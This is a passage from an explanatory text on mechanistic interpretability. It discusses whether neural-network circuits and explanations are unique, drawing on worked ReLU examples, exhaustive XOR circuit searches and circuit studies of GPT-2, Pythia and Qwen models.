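| Take a small step of gradient descent | no | yes |

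Sensitivity to weight noise is therefore a real property of a weight setting, and an engineer who plans to round the weights needs to know it. But a difference in sensitivity isn't evidence that the two networks use different mechanisms, because suitably rescaled noise would affect them equally.

### When the data leave the division of labour open

Synchronized neurons are harder to classify. Suppose the inputs to the running example are all 2 or above, so that both neurons are always on. We have seen three networks that all compute 7x − 1 on these inputs, but they divide the work between their neurons differently:

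| Network | f(2) | f(2) without the first neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1) | 13 | 1 |
| 2 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(3x − 1) | 13 | 5 |
| ReLU(7x − 1) + 0 ReLU(x − 1) | 13 | 0 |

In each of these networks, the first neuron contributes a definite amount at x = 2, which is 12, 8 or 13 depending on the network. But the networks' behaviour on the data gives no reason to prefer one of these values. Training could have stopped at any of the three networks, and if only the data matter, the sceptic is right to call the split an accident. The claim that the neurons jointly contribute 7x − 1 avoids this problem because it holds for all three.

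The networks give different outputs for inputs such as 0.25, so only the first row has the right function when all inputs are included. Every two-neuron ReLU network with that function has one neuron that contributes 12 at x = 2 and another that contributes 1. Whether the split between neurons is unique therefore depends on the set of inputs, and a claim of uniqueness is incomplete without specifying that set.

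This choice can determine whether two networks count as equivalent. Braun, Grant and Saxe also changed the input weights of their MNIST networks in directions that the training images never use. The simplest example is a weight from a pixel that is black in every image. Test error stayed the same on clean images, but noise in the inputs reached the altered weights and harmed these networks far more than the others. The networks can therefore be treated as equivalent only if the explanation is limited to clean digits.

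### Many circuits in one set of weights

The apparent failures of uniqueness so far have all involved more than one weight setting, but a network with fixed weights can also have several explanations. Suppose the running example, with its original weights, has the task of answering "yes" when the output is above zero. On the test inputs −2 and 2, the first neuron alone, the second neuron alone, and both together all give the right answers, so the network contains three circuits with perfect accuracy. Adding the test input 0.5 rules out the second neuron alone, and requiring the exact output rules out the first neuron alone as well.

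*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and his co-authors trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran two searches.

In one, they deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

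The other search started with two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that could play the role of each gate. A match had to pass interchange interventions, which replace the neurons' values with those from another input and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Even with only two candidate algorithms, 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

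Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found that wider layers increased the number of equivalent circuits in small networks, and that training for sparsity was only weakly associated with uniqueness.

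These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit has to produce the right answers but doesn't have to be minimal, so adding a harmless connection creates another circuit. The same algorithm in a different group of neurons also counts as a separate explanation. But the two XOR algorithms are different procedures, and both passed the standard causal test.

Parameter symmetry can't be the cause of the XOR network's 85 valid circuits, because they all come from the same weights. Removing the symmetry wouldn't reduce their number either. Suppose we put the network into a canonical form by reordering its neurons and, if its nonlinearity allows, rescaling them. For each of the 85 circuits, making the corresponding deletions in the canonical network gives a circuit with the same answers. Neither operation changes the number of valid circuits, so the canonical network would also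 have 85.

The causes lie in the tests and in the network's spare capacity. A stricter standard would help with the tests, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests drawing on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model describes a more detailed one. Under this standard, an explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component.

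### Circuits in pretrained models

Researchers have since asked the same question about language models, where they can't list every circuit but can look for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on a common task called indirect object identification. After a text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". They defined a circuit as a set of connections between heads and MLP layers, chosen from about 32,500. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the distinct connections in the two combined.

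Chen and colleagues stress that these are different structures, not rotated or relabelled versions of one structure, and conclude that a task has no single privileged circuit. They explain that the connections' contributions to the final decision approximately add up. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 connections out of 32,500, so many choices will have nearly the same sum. Nearly equal sums give the same answer because the right name only has to beat the wrong one.

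However, their measurements are consistent with the circuits sharing a core. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged about 930 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Yet with those 11 alone, the model chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. Deleting the first of the two circuits from the full model leaves 93 per cent of the second in place, but accuracy drops to 46 per cent, about chance. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Either way, it would be misleading to describe the model as normally running two independent mechanisms in parallel.

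In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits do different things. The task was to continue a sequence of random words that had appeared earlier in the text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialized. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word inputs also worked.

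Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and recall memorized pairs after another. The tests told the two mechanisms apart. They conclude that extraction picks one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones. They distinguish this from the freedom in a network's parameters, because all the circuits come from the same weights.

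The results in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) are less reassuring. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings for GPT-2 small on the names task, and translated each resulting circuit into a standard statement about the model. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 73 per cent of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement was that the early layers produce the behaviour, and the next most common was that the late layers do. The circuits' behaviour also agreed little more than chance would produce, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

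The two studies used different criteria for accepting a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one extraction method and chose settings that balanced a circuit's size against how well it reproduced the model. Mahale accepted any circuit the published settings allowed, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. With circuit size held fixed and left out of the statements, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed. Circuits that reproduce a model closely may therefore be interchangeable, but an analyst can't assume this of every circuit that a reasonable method returns.

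*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies individual neurons. Qwen3-1.7B answers "Scar" to a two-step question about *The Lion King*, but it answers "Simba" if the activations of 12 selected neurons are replaced with those from a question about the main character. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, for this and similar questions. Four neurons were enough to produce "Simba". For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change which answer the model preferred. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where all 12 neurons together changed the preference in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It happened mostly when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. The experiment shows which neurons can change an answer, not which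 ones normally produce it.

Whether a circuit appears stable also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers stay much the same across examples of a task, but deleting one task's circuit harms an unrelated task about as much. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task but vary from example to example.

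### Two readings of degeneracy

Weights can often change without changing the function a network computes, and this can be interpreted in two ways. One is that each choice of weights gives a different explanation. For example, if two copies of a neuron share an output weight of 3, splitting it into 1 and 2 gives a different account of what the copies do than splitting it into 103 and −100. The other is that an explanation can leave out whatever is free to vary, which here is everything about the two weights except their sum.

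Which explanation to use depends on its purpose. We can ignore the split when predicting outputs, but we need to know it to predict what happens when we delete one copy, because the deletion lowers the combined weight from 3 to 2 in one network and from 3 to −100 in another.

Leaving things out works well when the freedom forms a flat direction, as it does here, but less well when parts can stand in for one another. An earlier section described a network that computes w₁w₂x with both weights at zero, where either weight can change freely but changing both alters the output. Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where a chain of three connections on its own chooses the right name 87 per cent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two reduces it to about 31 per cent. Each connection is dispensable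 when tested alone, but an explanation that left out all three would be wrong. It must include the condition that at least two of them remain, which a list of essential parts can't express.
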